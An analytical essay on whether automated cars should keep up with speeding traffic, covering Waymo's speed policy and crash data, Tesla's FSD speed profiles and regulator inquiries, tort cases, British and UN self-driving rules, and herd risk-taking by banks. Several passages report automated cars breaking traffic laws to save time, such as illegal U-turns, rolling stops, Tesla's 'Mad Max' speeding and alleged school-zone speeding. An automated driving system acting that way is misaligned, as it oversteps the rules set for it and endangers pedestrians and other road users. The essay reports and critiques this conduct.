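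Waymo published these figures to show how common speeding is. On every type of street, though, most of the readings were at or below the limit, so a Waymo car that keeps to the limit there is not unusual and mostly has no faster majority to match. Slow-moving traffic may have lowered some of those readings, but Waymo's 2024 count, which left out congested stretches, still found fewer than half of drivers speeding.

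The same post shows how much difference 5 mph can make. Two drivers each react in 0.7 seconds and brake equally hard for the same object. The one doing 30 mph stops in 86 feet, just short of it. The one doing 35 mph needs 110 feet and is still going at about 21 mph on reaching the object. If the object is a person, most of the harm falls on someone outside the car. In *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, Moran (2025), a planning scholar who lives in San Francisco, finds it calming to have a Waymo car nearby when walking or cycling, because a collision at its speed is much easier to survive.

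Freeways are a harder case because traffic there often moves faster than the limit. Waymo began taking paying passengers on them in November 2025, around Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) describes the general policy as keeping up with traffic, up to the limit. The cars would keep to the limit even when the drivers around them did not, according to NBC News' *Waymo says its self-driving taxis will take customers on freeways*. Jacopo Sannazzaro, a product manager, allowed for exceptions only in "extraordinary circumstances". Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* mentions a smaller exception, which lets a car go slightly over the limit to change lanes. This can reduce the difference in speed between the car and the vehicles in the faster lane it is joining.

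They may therefore drive much slower than everyone else, as Lee (2025) pointed out in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, an industry newsletter from Road to Autonomy, called a car doing 65 mph in traffic doing 75 to 80 a "rolling obstacle" that forces others to brake and change lanes. If 1,000 cars an hour use a 15-mile stretch, the overtaking formula shows that about 31 of them will pass a car doing 65 mph when they are all doing 75, and about 43 when they are all doing 80. Google's old allowance would have cut those numbers to zero and about 12.

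It is unclear whether those extra overtakings affect safety. The newsletter relies on Solomon's 1964 figures, which exaggerate the danger of driving slowly. A car doing 65 in traffic moving at 75 to 80 is within the range where the Indiana figures showed no added risk, although the Indiana roads were not freeways.

A slow car can also keep out of the way. Harry Campbell, one of the first passengers to ride a driverless Waymo taxi on the Los Angeles freeways, noticed that the car stayed mostly in the right-hand lanes and never went above 65 mph, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. But Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, considers the right lane a poor place to drive in *Going the Speed Limit*, because other cars are constantly joining there or braking for exits.

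Campbell would have liked the car to go faster, and Templeton builds an argument for speeding on passengers like that. Suppose that human drivers at 75 mph have one fatal crash every 180 million miles. A self-driving car has one every 300 million miles at 75 mph and one every 360 million at 65. These are Templeton's guesses. Over 360 million miles they amount to 2 fatal crashes for the human drivers, 1.2 for the fast self-driving cars and 1 for the slow ones. If everyone accepts the slow car, it is the safest choice. But some owners will lose patience and drive themselves at 75. If a share s of the miles goes that way, the total is:

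Fatal crashes = 1 × (1 − s) + 2 × s = 1 + s

When s is above 0.2, that is worse than the faster car's 1.2 fatal crashes. This safety argument for speeding is based on people's wish to save time, not on speed differentials, and it depends on how much safer the software is than the people who would take over from it. It fits a privately owned car better than a taxi, because taxi passengers can't take the wheel, though they can order a human driver next time.

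Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. Waymo paused the rides because of how the cars handled roadworks, not their speed. The rides might eventually have shown how a car that keeps to the speed limit fares among faster traffic.

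### "Confidently assertive" driving

Waymo has also moved towards human habits on city streets. Its cars used to be known for extreme politeness, waiting at stop signs and letting everyone else in. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said the change was "really necessary" to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, where a car that is too passive becomes disruptive.

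Google had faced the same problem years earlier at junctions where all four roads have a stop sign. According to Templeton, other drivers kept taking the test car's turn, so it waited a long time. The engineers then programmed it to set off when its turn came, even if someone else was trying to go first, and to give way only if the other driver refused to. The car breaks no rule by doing this, because it is taking its own turn.

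Some of the driving Bindley reports does break traffic rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo car after watching it make a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. In San Francisco, a Waymo car at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo car making a rolling stop, slowing at a junction without fully stopping. Waymo replied that it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

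Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. He told Bindley that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line and also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so someone stuck behind a parked delivery truck has to break one of the rules. A human would drive around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

These behaviours save time, but none of them brings a car's speed closer to that of the traffic, so they shouldn't be grouped with Google's 10 mph allowance merely because human drivers do all of them. An illegal U-turn saves a detour, and a rolling stop or an early turn saves a few seconds. Passing the truck also saves time, but it is easier to defend because the people waiting behind benefit too. Ludwick's reason, too, was about delay and the growth of the service.

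Assertive driving could still reduce crashes in another way. If Schoettle was right that the early test cars surprised people by braking where no human would, a car that hesitates less is easier for the driver behind to predict. A car can hesitate less while obeying every rule. Waymo's undated help page, *Fully autonomous FAQs*, still describes the driving as "cautious and defensive" and warns passengers to expect more sudden braking than they are used to.

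### What Waymo's crash record can show

In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The comparison counted every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, or 841 fewer. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

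If 841 crashes are 82% of the human total, then human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Those 185 include every injury crash in which an impatient driver ran into a Waymo car from behind. Even if driving slower than the traffic had caused all of them, the cars would still have had less than a fifth of the crashes of human drivers. So the fear of 2015, that a car which follows the rules will be in more crashes than an ordinary one, has not come true for crashes that injure people. (The Michigan estimate also covered minor crashes, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

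The figures can't show whether the same cars would have been even safer if they had matched the speed of traffic. Waymo's software differs from a human driver in much more than its speed. It doesn't drink, look at a phone or fall asleep, and it can watch every direction at once. These advantages could easily hide a small increase in crashes from driving slowly, or account for most of the safety gain that a supporter of speed limits might credit to the limit. Waymo's summary doesn't break the crashes down by speed or type of road, or separate those in which another car struck from behind. Answering the question would require running cars with the same software on the same roads and randomly assigning each trip either to stay within the limit or to be free to keep up with traffic.

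Waymo's crash record gives a little more evidence about the change to assertive driving. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, Waymo had driven about 100 million miles and was reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By the following summer the reduction was 95%. A sharp rise in serious crashes after the change would have lowered that figure. But such crashes are rare, and the mix of cities and roads may have changed too, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

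### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and chooses a speed while the driver watches the road. In February 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because an earlier version could roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The feature, which Tesla removed with a software update, worked only when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. The car therefore had no traffic to match, and rolling through only saved time. Templeton defends rolling stops because a car that can see the whole junction can detect when it is safe not to stop. Even if that is right, it shows only that rolling stops do little harm, not that stopping is dangerous.

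Tesla's approach to speed was closer to Google's at first. Sherwood News quotes one model's owner's manual on a setting called "Max Speed Offset", which lets the driver choose what percentage above the speed limit the car may go if it needs to "match the flow of traffic". As written, the rule is meant to reduce the difference between the car's speed and that of the traffic around it, up to a maximum the driver sets.

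A new version of Tesla's FSD in October 2025 changed how the car chooses its speed. According to the release notes, reprinted in The Autopian's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max Mode' Will Ignore Speed Limits, Sense*, the system would now use "a mix of driver profile, speed limit, and surrounding traffic". The driver picks the profile, and according to the notes, more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed. The slowest is Sloth. The fastest, Mad Max, has higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry, the next one down.

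A profile contains no information about the traffic. If two Teslas on the same stretch of road go at different speeds because one owner chose Sloth and the other Mad Max, they can't both be matching the cars around them. Repeated lane changes also suggest that a car isn't matching the traffic, since it would have little reason to make them if it were. The Autopian describes a video in which a Tesla in Mad Max mode reached 82 mph where the limit was 55. If the surrounding traffic was going slower than 68.5 mph, the midpoint between those speeds, a car driving at the limit would have matched it more closely than the Tesla did.

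When Reuters asked Tesla about Mad Max mode, the company didn't answer directly but reposted a social media message recommending it to people who are running late, as Shepardson reported in October 2025. The mode therefore belongs with the behaviours that save time, at least when it drives the car faster than the surrounding traffic.

Tesla's driverless taxis are harder to classify. Videos from their launch in Austin in mid-2025 showed them going 5 mph or more over the limit. Sherwood News reports that Tesla enthusiasts who took part in the launch called this safer because it doesn't disturb the flow of traffic. Tesla did not respond to questions. If the surrounding cars were going just as fast, speeding did reduce the difference in speed between them and the taxis, but a speedometer reading alone can't show that. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon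 University, argued that the concern should be for pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, not for which taxi is safer for its passenger.

### The US regulator's inquiries

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas equipped with FSD. According to Shepardson, the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and then crashed. Later that month the agency also asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max mode, and stressed that the person behind the wheel remains fully responsible.

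A car that drives through a red light into other vehicles can't be matching their behaviour, and a software failure is more likely than Tesla having intended it. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey that may also have been a software failure. Tesla's data confirmed that its driver assistance was on, but that alone doesn't show whether the system misread the junction. An inquiry that covers both errors and deliberate speeding can find a serious defect without settling whether a car should ever keep up with speeding traffic.

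The investigation appears to have been unresolved in September 2026, when Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) recounted the dispute with a headline about 2.88 million Teslas under investigation. The following month, NHTSA opened a separate file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives an estimate of about 1,000 vehicles covered by the petition. It lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

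If the allegation is true, the reason for the speeding depends on what the other cars were doing. If they had slowed down for the school, a taxi that didn't was increasing the difference between its speed and theirs to save a few seconds. If they were speeding too, the taxi was matching their speed, which may have made its passenger safer but put the children crossing the road in more danger.

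## Does common practice excuse a machine in law?

If a self-driving taxi kept up with traffic speeding past a school and hit a child, its maker might argue in court that the taxi drove the way everyone there drives. Businesses in other industries have tried a similar defence. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known reply in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats.

### Tugs without working radios

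In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were heading from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day there was a gale. The last barge behind each tug sprang a leak, its pumps failed and it sank, though both crews survived. The owners of the lost coal and barges argued that the tugs should have taken shelter.

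Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a text for economics students, reproduces Hand's account of the weather forecasts. On 8 March, a report from Arlington predicted increasing winds. Another tow bound for New York received it around noon, and its master, who could also see the barometer falling, decided to shelter. Three more tows did the same, partly because of his example, though the masters who testified had received the forecast too. The evening report predicted stronger winds, becoming "fresh to strong". The Hooper and the Montrose missed it because the only radios on board were the crew's own, and they weren't working.

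The tugs' owner could point out that radios were not yet standard equipment. Only one company supplied them to its tugs, and the others left the matter to their crews. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever most people in a trade do. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that the courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection, so he held the tugs liable.

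Hand could have reached the same result without this general rule, because he also found that the owner had no custom to rely on, as some tugs had radios and some didn't. Later courts took up the rule anyway. At least 250 cases cite the opinion, and Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an index of these cases, includes a 2003 case against a hotel in which a New Jersey appeals court quoted the opinion.

American courts still generally let a company use the fact that it followed its industry's practice as evidence that it took reasonable care. An injured person can use a departure from that practice as evidence of carelessness, but neither kind of evidence settles the case. Custom deserves some weight because it shows what experienced people find practical and worth the cost, though it deserves less when someone else bears the harm. For example, a tug owner who didn't buy radios saved their full price,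 while much of the loss in a storm fell on the owners of the barges and the coal.

### When everyone is speeding

A tug with a radio is safer than one without, whatever other tugs carry. Hand's ruling therefore deals with a custom that had fallen behind the available technology, not one that makes it dangerous to be different. A driver who speeds in fast traffic could defend it with two arguments. The first is that speeding is reasonable on that road because everybody does it. The second is that keeping to the limit would have been more dangerous because everybody else was speeding. Only the first argument treats custom as a standard of care, while the second treats the traffic as a hazard, like ice on the road.

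The first argument is generally no defence to a speeding charge, because the offence is exceeding the limit, whatever other drivers were doing. It is also weak in a claim for damages, because many American courts treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, and others treat it as evidence of negligence. Police may ignore a car slightly over the limit, but its speed is still unlawful.

The second argument has occasionally worked for other traffic rules. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car had hit a brother and sister from behind as they walked along a highway. The law required pedestrians to walk facing oncoming traffic, and they were on the other side, where traffic was light. Traffic on the required side was very heavy. New York's highest court refused to treat their breach of the rule as negligence in itself, since obeying it would have put them in more danger.

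A driver who used the same reasoning to defend speeding would have to prove that driving at the limit was more dangerous on that road, and that moving to a slower lane would not have solved the problem. The studies of motorway speeds do little to prove either. A car that speeds up can also hurt people outside it more badly, whereas two people walking on the quieter side of a road reduce their own danger and add hardly any to anyone else's.

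### Should a self-driving car use the speeding tolerance?

In November 2018, Britain's two Law Commissions, the independent bodies that recommend legal reforms for England and Wales and for Scotland, began consulting on self-driving cars. In question 41, they asked whether such a car should ever be allowed to exceed the speed limit "within current accepted tolerances". Police guidance at the time set the enforcement threshold at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph where the limit is 30 and 79 mph where it is 70. On the example motorway, where the limit is 110 km/h, the threshold would be about 124 km/h, still 6 km/h slower than the traffic.

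The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) summarises the views of 123 people and organisations on whether a self-driving car should ever speed. About 60 said it never should, and a similar number thought it might need to in some situations. None wanted the cars to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads, at least for now.

Motorists were more permissive. In January 2019 the RAC, a British motoring organisation, asked 2,201 members of its opinion panel about several situations. If the car stayed within the police tolerance, 68% would let it speed to maintain traffic flow and 75% to avoid braking sharply on reaching a lower limit. Support rose to 85% for speeding "in the interests of safety", such as overtaking quickly to avoid a collision. That question assumed speeding would make people safer, so the 85% isn't evidence that it does. The respondents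 were also drivers, who share the habit and don't bear all of its risks.

Transport Canada, the Canadian government's transport department, considered it arguably reasonable to let manufacturers' cars get closer to the speed of the human drivers around them by going 5 to 10 km/h over the limit, because differences in speed can be a significant factor in collisions. On the example motorway, a car could then go at most 120 km/h instead of 110, which would halve the gap between its speed and that of the traffic. It is unclear from the motorway studies whether this would prevent any crashes.

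The insurer Zurich also warned that cars unable to match traffic moving at lawful speeds might frustrate other drivers. It cited improved safety on the A9 in Scotland after lorries there were allowed to do 50 mph instead of 40. There, though, the authorities changed the limit. When a limit creates dangerous differences in speed, changing it lets every driver adjust lawfully, and whoever sets it can weigh the risk to everyone, which a manufacturer choosing a setting for its own cars has less reason to do.

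Most of the other examples were emergencies. Amey, an infrastructure company, imagined a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry comes into view in the car's lane. Speeding up might get the car past the first lorry before it reached the second. PACTS, a British road-safety body that advises Parliament, replied that the software should keep the car out of such situations. This is a different problem from matching the group, because the reason to go faster for a few seconds is an obstacle, which would be there even if every other driver kept to the limit.

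PACTS opposed any use of the tolerance, except for small, brief variations caused by things like hills. It pointed out that police leave a margin because their equipment isn't perfectly accurate and they want to concentrate on serious offenders. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin added that the margin allows for inaccurate old speedometers and moments of inattention. A self-driving car has neither problem, so if its software holds it at 79 mph in a 70 mph zone, somebody chose that speed. PACTS also thought it wrong to let machines do what the law forbids people to do, and could not see how a manufacturer would escape liability for a crash after deliberately programming a car to break the law.

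Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, objected that using the tolerance would endanger pedestrians. It also warned that any tolerance would "effectively become the new limit", because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive. If buyers prefer a car that arrives sooner, each manufacturer gains by using the whole tolerance, whether or not its rivals do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires an enforced rule. Software can also hold a car at exactly the highest speed allowed on every trip, which few human drivers do. If average traffic speed rose from 70 mph to 79, the fourth-power formula would predict about 62% more deaths, since (79 ÷ 70)⁴ = 1.62. On roads where people already drive at 79, the cars would make an existing habit harder to change.

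The warning is a prediction, and not all manufacturers have behaved as it implies. Waymo generally keeps its cars within the speed limit, while Tesla has sold cars with settings that allow speeds well above it. The International Underwriting Association could accept a car speeding up to finish overtaking, but it would have ruled out speeding at a user's request. That condition would remove the main way for manufacturers to compete on speed, though a manufacturer could still set a high speed for all its cars.

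### What the 2024 Act counts as lawful driving

Parliament's definitions in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* come close to answering question 41. The government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". It drives legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". An infraction is anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control.

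Speeding clearly counts, and the definition makes no exception for a car that speeds because others do. A car programmed to follow fast traffic would commit an infraction whenever it did so, which on some roads would be most of the time. Its risk of breaking the law could hardly be acceptably low. The phrase "acceptably low" does leave the government some latitude over occasional lapses, such as a car creeping over the limit on a downhill stretch.

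The penalties also differ from those for a human driver. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, and a company is responsible instead. A single infraction allows, but doesn't require, the government to change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation without the company's agreement. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so one car's speeding could affect thousands of others with the same software, which is appropriate when they all share the same speeding policy.

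### Which human drivers set the standard

The Act also requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles that covers both the vehicles' own performance and collective risk. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them.

The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its first principle is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws, explicitly including speed limits, and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules. The draft has no exception for keeping up with traffic. Another principle calls for timely action to avoid harm, which could conflict with the first in an emergency like Amey's. The draft doesn't rank the ten principles, and the Act requires the government to have "particular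 regard" to them, which is weaker than making each one an absolute rule.

The draft also avoids judging vehicles by how people commonly drive. If the standard were the average driver, and the average driver speeds, a company could argue that its speeding car drove normally. The department treats careful and competent driving as a higher standard than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Under the tenth principle, any human data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

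On a road where nearly everyone speeds, the drivers who set the standard are therefore a small minority. In the opening example's invented figures, when 90% of the traffic is fast, a slow driver's risk is 7.4 and the average is 6.05. A self-driving car that keeps to the limit with a risk of 7 is safer than the human drivers who follow the rules but less safe than the average. It does well under the tenth principle, which compares it with people who face the same faster traffic. If keeping to the limit really were riskier than speeding in such traffic, the careful standard would not be the safer one for the people in the car. The Adelaide studies found that slower cars had no higher risk of an injury crash, which suggests that this problem is uncommon, at least on roads like those.

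The tenth principle covers the data used to assess a vehicle but doesn't directly cover the data used to train it. A company could still train software on recordings of ordinary drivers, many of whom speed, but it would have to make sure the software itself didn't speed.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to produce reliable figures, so the draft judges a vehicle mainly by how it behaves. With a numerical target, a company could try to show that its cars crashed less when they sped to keep up with traffic, but under the draft a speeding car does badly on the first principle even if the company is right. A standard of behaviour is easier to apply, but if keeping up did prevent crashes on some motorway, data from cars that always obeyed the limit could not show it.

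The department expects the roads as a whole to become safer if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver. This is likely when careful driving is also safer for the individual. It doesn't follow automatically, because in the opening example a lone slow driver among fast ones raised the total risk. The Act at least provides a check by requiring the government to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year.

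### Objections to the careful and competent standard

The Department for Transport asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and received 80 responses. According to its summary, a number of respondents counted obeying all traffic laws as part of careful and competent driving, and some thought full compliance with the Highway Code should be the standard. Several wanted machines to meet a higher standard than people and to avoid behaviours such as speeding. Others feared that a higher standard would raise costs and delay the arrival of self-driving cars that might save lives.

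Two respondents raised a concern closer to the motorway problem. One thought a higher standard might produce cars that other road users found too cautious. The other wanted the cars to be predictable, so that they wouldn't reduce overall safety by making human drivers behave worse. The draft includes a principle on predictable behaviour, which it describes as acting in ways others understand and signalling clearly. A car doing exactly 70 mph can meet that description even when the cars around it are doing 80.

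The phrase "careful and competent" still has no settled meaning. Participants in public workshops for the department found it somewhat ambiguous, though they accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant a higher standard than average. The Dutch vehicle authority has a stricter version in mind for automated lane-keeping systems, based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. ITS UK, an industry body, supported Britain's draft in September but asked for clear definitions and objective measures in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

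The government does not appear to have responded to the consultation by early December 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it can take effect, and no vehicle can be authorised until then. The department expects all the rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Rules outside Britain

The international standard is similar. A United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, a week after Britain published its draft (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The version awaiting adoption, as quoted by Britain's transport department, required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials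 that their systems comply with traffic rules. So a manufacturer can't meet the UN standard just by showing that its cars drive like most people.

Driver assistance is a separate matter, because a person remains responsible for watching the road. European Union countries may vote on approving Tesla's system as early as 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The *Q&A* includes a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit. If the driver has chosen the speed, the manufacturer can more easily treat speeding as the driver's decision.

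California has the kind of exception that Britain's draft leaves out. Under regulations adopted in 2018, a manufacturer that wanted to deploy driverless cars had to certify that they were designed to obey the state's traffic laws, except when breaking one was necessary to make the car's occupants or other road users safer. The exception resembles the reasoning in *Tedla*. A manufacturer could try to argue that the speed of the other cars made it necessary to break the limit, though the exception gives no weight to the mere fact that everyone else speeds.

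That exception covers the safety of the occupants or of other people, and doesn't expressly require a manufacturer to weigh one against the other. Read literally, it might excuse a car that sped up to protect its passenger but put everyone else in more danger. Britain's draft makes that harder to defend, because its sixth principle calls for minimising risk to both occupants and other road users, without a disproportionate increase for any group. Even in California, the manufacturer would have to show that speeding was necessary, which would be hard if the car could safely have stayed in a slower lane.

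## Banks that gamble because their rivals do

A bank that takes the same risks as its rivals may be in less danger than one that takes those risks alone, because governments are more likely to rescue banks when many are failing than when only one is. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models how this could happen. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. It is collective here because a bank's protection depends on how many other banks took the same risk. The danger of differing from other banks therefore depends on what the authorities decide to do in a crisis, whereas the danger of driving differently from everyone else on a motorway depends on physics.

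### Why authorities rescue a crowd

Banks borrow money for days or months and lend it for years. They profit from this maturity mismatch, but get into trouble if they suddenly need money and can't borrow it. In the model, each bank first chooses how much cash to hold. Holding less cash lets it invest in more projects and earn more if all goes well. Later, a shock may hit every bank's projects at once, and each bank must then put more money into its projects or abandon them.

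The bank can borrow some of that money, but only against the part of the project's eventual return that it can credibly promise to lenders. If that part is ρ for each unit of money the project needs, and lenders require R back for each unit they lend, they will lend ρ/R. The bank must supply the rest:

Cash needed per unit = 1 − ρ/R

R is normally 1 in the model, so if ρ is 0.6, a bank needs 0.4 in cash for each unit. If the authorities push R down to 0.8, it needs only 0.25, and at 0.6 it needs none. Low enough interest rates can therefore save even a bank that kept no cash.

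But low rates reduce what savers earn, and savers lose more when banks borrow more. Low rates also make credit cheap for the whole economy, which funds projects that aren't worth doing. This waste is the same whether one bank is in trouble or all of them are, while the benefit of a rescue grows with the number of banks it saves. So the authorities let a bank fail if it gambled alone, but cut rates if most banks gambled.

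Either outcome can sustain itself. If banks expect no rescue, they hold enough cash, so the authorities have no reason to cut rates after a shock. If banks expect a rescue, they hold too little, and the authorities then have to choose between a costly rescue and mass failure. The banks' choices are strategic complements, because holding little cash becomes more attractive to each bank as more of the others do it. The authorities could try to prevent this by promising never to rescue anyone, but once most banks are about to fail, breaking the promise does less harm than keeping it.

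A government can also give money directly to one struggling bank without changing interest rates for everyone. Farhi and Tirole extended the model to allow this, but assumed that the authorities can't tell which banks need help, so direct payments waste money on some banks that don't. In the extended model, the authorities still rely on low rates and add direct payments only when a large share of banks is in trouble.

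### An example with 20 banks

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 20 banks, each of which can be safe or risky. A safe bank always earns 5. A risky bank normally earns 6, but there is a one-in-four chance of a shock that makes every risky bank fail and lose 20 unless the authorities rescue it. Each failure costs the public 10. A rescue costs the public 100, however many banks it covers, and the risky banks then earn 6 as usual. Authorities who compare only these public costs will rescue the banks when more than 10 would otherwise fail.

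A bank that gambles alone can therefore expect:

¾ × 6 + ¼ × (−20) = −0.5

A bank that gambles along with at least ten others gets 6 whether or not the shock comes.

| Number of risky banks | Safe bank's expected earnings | Risky bank's expected earnings | Total for banks and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 92 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.5 | 20 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 86 |
| 20 | – | 6 | 95 |

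The last column shows the banks' total expected earnings minus the expected cost to the public. When every bank is risky, they earn 120 in total, and a one-in-four chance of a rescue costing 100 takes off 25, leaving 95. That is less than the 100 they produce when all are safe, yet both outcomes are equilibria. If one bank turned safe while the other 19 stayed risky, it would earn 5 instead of 6, and a rescue would cost the public just as much.

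The example differs from the motorway in two ways. First, every driver in the fast crowd would be better off if they all slowed down, but the banks earn more when they all gamble, at the public's expense. In Farhi and Tirole's full model, banks also prefer the outcomes that are worst for society. Second, a safe bank is in no extra danger when the others gamble, because it earns 5 either way, although in reality a wave of failures could hurt it too. A bank therefore joins in for the extra profit rather than to protect itself, once the crowd has made gambling safe.

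Gambling also pays off only if the banks are fairly sure of a rescue. If a risky bank in the crowd thinks the authorities will step in with probability p, its expected earnings are −0.5 + 6.5p. That exceeds the safe bank's 5 only if p is above about 85%. With these figures, the authorities could make the safe choice more profitable by convincing banks that the chance of a rescue is below that level, without ruling one out.

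The number of failing banks needed to trigger a rescue depends on whose losses the authorities count. If they also counted the banks' own losses, each failure would cost 36 instead of 10, because a failing bank loses 20 when it could have earned 6. A rescue would then be worthwhile for just three banks. A government that cares more about its banks can therefore make it easier for them to gamble together.

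### Why banks choose the same risks

A bank that hopes to be rescued with the others needs to be in trouble when they are. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, studied banks that can lend either to an industry of their own or to one they all share. The industries are equally risky, so a bank's choice affects how many others fail with it but not its own chance of failing.

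When a few banks fail in this model, the surviving banks buy them, and the failed banks' owners get nothing. When many fail, the survivors can't afford them all. Outside investors could buy the rest but would run them less well, so the regulator may prefer to bail some out and let their owners carry on.

If 20 banks each have a one-in-four chance of failing, and their risks are unrelated, more than 10 will fail together only about 0.4% of the time. If they have all lent to the same industry, all 20 will fail together 25% of the time. A bank that would rather fail with many others than alone therefore has a strong reason to lend where the others do.

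A bank also has a reason not to copy its rivals, because if it survives when they fail, it can buy them cheaply. Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest strengthening this incentive by giving surviving banks money to buy failed ones, instead of bailing out the failed banks. In their model, the two policies cost the same once a crisis has started, but helping the survivors rewards banks for having taken different risks. This policy can't work if every bank fails.

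The studies that Acharya and Yorulmazer review support the assumption that authorities are more lenient when many banks are weak. Brown and Dinc looked at large failing banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s and found that governments took longer to close or take over a bank when others in the country were weak too. Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair studied 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. Authorities usually looked for a private solution when a single bank failed, but provided support in system-wide crises and very rarely closed banks.

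### Citigroup before the crash

Many large banks took similar risks before the 2008 financial crisis. They set up separate companies called conduits, which bought long-term assets with money raised by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a short-term debt. The conduits had to repay this debt after less than a month on average, and they usually did so by selling more. The conduits had almost no capital, so the banks promised to provide cash if buyers disappeared. Farhi and Tirole report that in January 2007 this debt equalled 77.4% of Citibank's equity (the owners' stake in the bank) and 201.1% of ABN Amro's.

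The rescue was also large. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero, and by March 2009 its balance sheet had tripled to $2.7 trillion. All this is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that banks took the risks because they expected help. Conduits were attractive even without that expectation, because they let banks get around rules on how much capital they had to hold.

Farhi and Tirole illustrate their argument with a remark by Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing "you've got to get up and dance". According to CNN Money, he added, "We're still dancing."

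Prince's remark doesn't mention a rescue. He later told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he had been talking about leveraged lending (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt), not mortgages. The Irish Times (2010) reported that he also said he had asked regulators to curb risky lending. If so, he was like the hockey player who would have worn a helmet if the league had required everyone to. But the banks in Farhi and Tirole's model gain from gambling together, so they have no reason to ask for a rule. Prince's request makes more sense if he was afraid of losing business or looking worse than his rivals.

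The rescue didn't protect everyone at Citigroup from losses. Prince lost his job in November 2007 after $11 billion of new losses, and told the inquiry that he had lost most of his wealth. The government came to own a third of the company, and Citigroup's shares fell to a few dollars each. Shareholders who had foreseen this would have had little reason to want the bank to gamble. The bank's lenders did much better, and if they expected to be protected, they may have lent to it beforehand at too low an interest rate.

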